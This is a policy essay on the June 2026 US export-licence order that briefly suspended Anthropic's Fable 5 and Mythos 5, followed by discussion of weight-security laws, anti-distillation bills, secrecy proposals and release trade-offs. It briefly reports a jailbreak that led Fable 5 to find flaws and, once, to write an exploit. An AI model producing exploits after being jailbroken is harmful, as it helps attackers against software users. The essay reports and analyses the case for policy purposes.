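On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order stated that the scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

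Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 itself. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

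According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* traces the concern to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Tech Policy Press gives another possible reason, from a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The government has not published the letter, so outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered most.

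Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would, in Anthropic's view, stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

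The more than 100 security experts and executives who asked the government to lift the order made a similar case. They included people from Adobe and Nvidia, the Associated Press reports. According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak only allowed a security review of code, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.7 could do the same review. They also warned against taking the best defensive tools away from defenders.

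These two points are in tension. If other models were nearly as good, attackers gained little from Fable 5, but defenders could also switch to another model without losing much. The experts' strongest argument is about the disruption, since a security team that has built its work around one model cannot replace it quickly.

The legal basis was also new. The department cited its powers to control emerging technologies and to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it had none.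 A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it before a court had settled the question.

On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It revoked the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models became available again the next day. DW cites a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also added an improved safety classifier to Fable 5.

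The order would have interrupted any distillation of the two models, but it did not make their weights harder to steal. Allies also learned from it how easily they could lose access. Companies and government bodies in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

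Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on systems of their own. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Losing every closed American model would seriously harm an ally's flaw-finding programme, but the programme could fall back on open-weight models, which are only months behind in cyber skills.

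American critics objected more to the method than to the aim. The Council on Foreign Relations blamed the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which left the government to improvise with export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. American restrictions on exporting strong encryption are a precedent. They had largely collapsed by 2000 because anyone could copy the software and read the published research. The precedent fits open-weight models best. A well-guarded closed model is easier to control because nobody outside has a copy.

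### Duties to guard the weights

Other laws put the obligation on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but the law sets no minimum level of security. They must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model could have no duty under that provision to tell anyone.

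The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must defend against insiders as well as outsiders, and must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts any model less capable than the best open-weight model, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

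The main legal duty to protect military AI in the United States comes from section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make its contractors follow it. The framework must cover source code, model weights and development methods, so it includes algorithmic insights, which the 2025 export rule left out. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, expects the Pentagon's buying power to spread these rules to commercial AI.

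The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, still a bill in August 2025, would have the National Security Agency prepare a security playbook for highly sensitive AI. The playbook would help companies that want to defend themselves but would not compel others to do so. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers disclose how they vet staff and prevent theft. They would also have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The bill would give the government some of the data it lacks on attempted and successful thefts.

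The FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to report safety incidents and undergo outside audits. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the first draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues describe a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws.

### Sanctions and bills against distillation

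Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department needs only reasonable cause to add a company. If listing failed, the government could ban American cloud companies from supplying the distillers with computing power for training, and then cut them off from the American financial system. Just Security acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace.

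Listing alone has not worked so far. The department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, in January 2025, yet American agencies say that it later distilled American models. One gap in the law, according to CNAS, was that the department did not regard answering a request over the internet as an export, so an American developer could legally serve a listed company. The June order treated such answers from Anthropic's models as exports. If a court had upheld that interpretation, the Entity List would have become much more effective against distillers, but the ruling would also have threatened ordinary foreign customers of American software.

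The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports two objections. The act's definition of distillation relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. Its public list of offenders could rest on AI companies' accusations that nobody has independently checked. Critics want the act to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. That seems a reasonable safeguard, because the accusers are the distillers' competitors.

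Some existing laws hinder defenders. A distiller can spread its questions across several American companies, so each sees only a small part of the campaign. CNAS finds that the companies hesitate to share information because they are unsure what competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which protects customers' data, allow. CNAS wants official guidance that they may exchange account details and hashes of suspicious prompts without revealing the prompts. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

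The table shows where these measures stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force |
| EU code of practice | In use and voluntary, though the duty behind it is binding |
| Section 1513 (Pentagon contractors) | Law, but contractors are bound only through later procurement rules |
| S. 5601 (Pentagon AI suppliers) | Referred to a Senate committee |
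| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Referred to a House committee |

In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the model theft act. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence bill offers a faster route. The House version, passed in July, includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

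### Military-grade protection and its critics

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks commercial companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he proposes three levels of regulation. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information but keep their weights and new methods secret. The most dangerous models would be protected like nuclear facilities. The government would audit their data centres, staff would need security clearances, and the models and the methods behind them would be classified as state secrets.

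Arnold has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he does not propose this lightly. His best argument is that secure buildings and supply chains take years to create, while models improve within months. Prosecutions such as Ding's come too late to prevent the loss. He also wants the government to share the cost. But his criteria for a high-risk model, such as strategic planning and the potential for both civilian and military use, could cover any frontier model. Unlike a nuclear facility, a flaw-finding programme has to serve customers, and Anthropic could not have shared Mythos Preview with Glasswing's members in other countries if the model had been a state secret.

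Secrecy can also hide a defence's faults from the people who rely on it. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that the Patriot missile defence had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, studied television recordings and concluded that Patriot had destroyed few warheads, if any. In 1992 Pentagon security officials told him that his published article contained secret information. Later that year, Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Patriot did not use modern AI, but an AI detector would be at least as hard for outsiders to judge. Letting independent experts with security clearances see the test results would reduce this problem without making the results public.

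Limiting access by nationality would exclude much of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That fall could have many causes, but it leaves American developers with fewer replacements for anyone they exclude.

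### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. Over time it brought more cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. In 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, partly because some were in China, where American police could not arrest them.

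Several prominent cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no evidence that prejudice had driven the cases, but added that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

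Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. In their 2023 study, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using publication records from more than 113,000 scientists. After the National Institutes of Health began related investigations in 2018, scientists who worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who worked with colleagues in other countries. The drop was clearer after accounting for the publications' influence.

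Both studies measure the initiative's harms, not how many thefts it prevented. But those harms fell largely on scientists who did open research and had no secrets to steal. Compartments and access logs, by contrast, affect only the people who work with a particular secret, whatever their origin. A rival also gains if an experienced researcher feels unwelcome and leaves to work for it, legally taking along years of tacit knowledge.

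### When wide release helps defenders

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom points out that a developer can be open about some things and secret about others. He considers openness about safety methods and goals beneficial in both the short and the long run. Sharing code and scientific results also does mostly good at first, because more people can use and improve them, but it could later make the race to build very powerful AI more competitive and leave developers less room for caution. On this view, a company could publish how it tests for backdoors while keeping its training recipe secret.

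In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. Publication does little harm if attackers would have found the information anyway or cannot use it. It does the most good when a remedy exists and defenders can apply it widely. Software flaws often meet this condition, because a maintainer can write one repair for millions of users, but many other dangers from AI have no such repair.

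A simple model shows what this means for a flaw-finding AI. Suppose that N flaws are waiting for repair and defenders fix r of them a month. Restricting the model gives them a head start of g months before attackers get something similar. Releasing it to everyone removes the head start but might raise the repair rate to R. If attackers can exploit each flaw from the day they have the model until its repair, wide release leaves fewer flaws exposed for less time when

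N² / R < (N − r × g)² / r

Anthropic's dashboard implied about 4,458 unfixed findings and 97 repairs a month. Wide release would be better than a restricted release that gives defenders a six-month head start if it raised repairs above about 129 a month, an increase of a third. The required increase is small because, at the current rate, defenders can fix only about 13% of the flaws during the head start. A company that can repair all its flaws within six months would be better off with the restriction.

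Wide release might not even achieve that increase, because volunteer maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports. The model also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, whereas defenders can use a head start to fix the worst ones first. Money and staff for maintainers would speed up repairs without helping attackers.

The case for wide release is much weaker for a missile-warning model. Few outsiders have infrared recordings of missile launches, so hardly anyone could help improve the model. A rival with missiles of its own, however, could study it for weaknesses.
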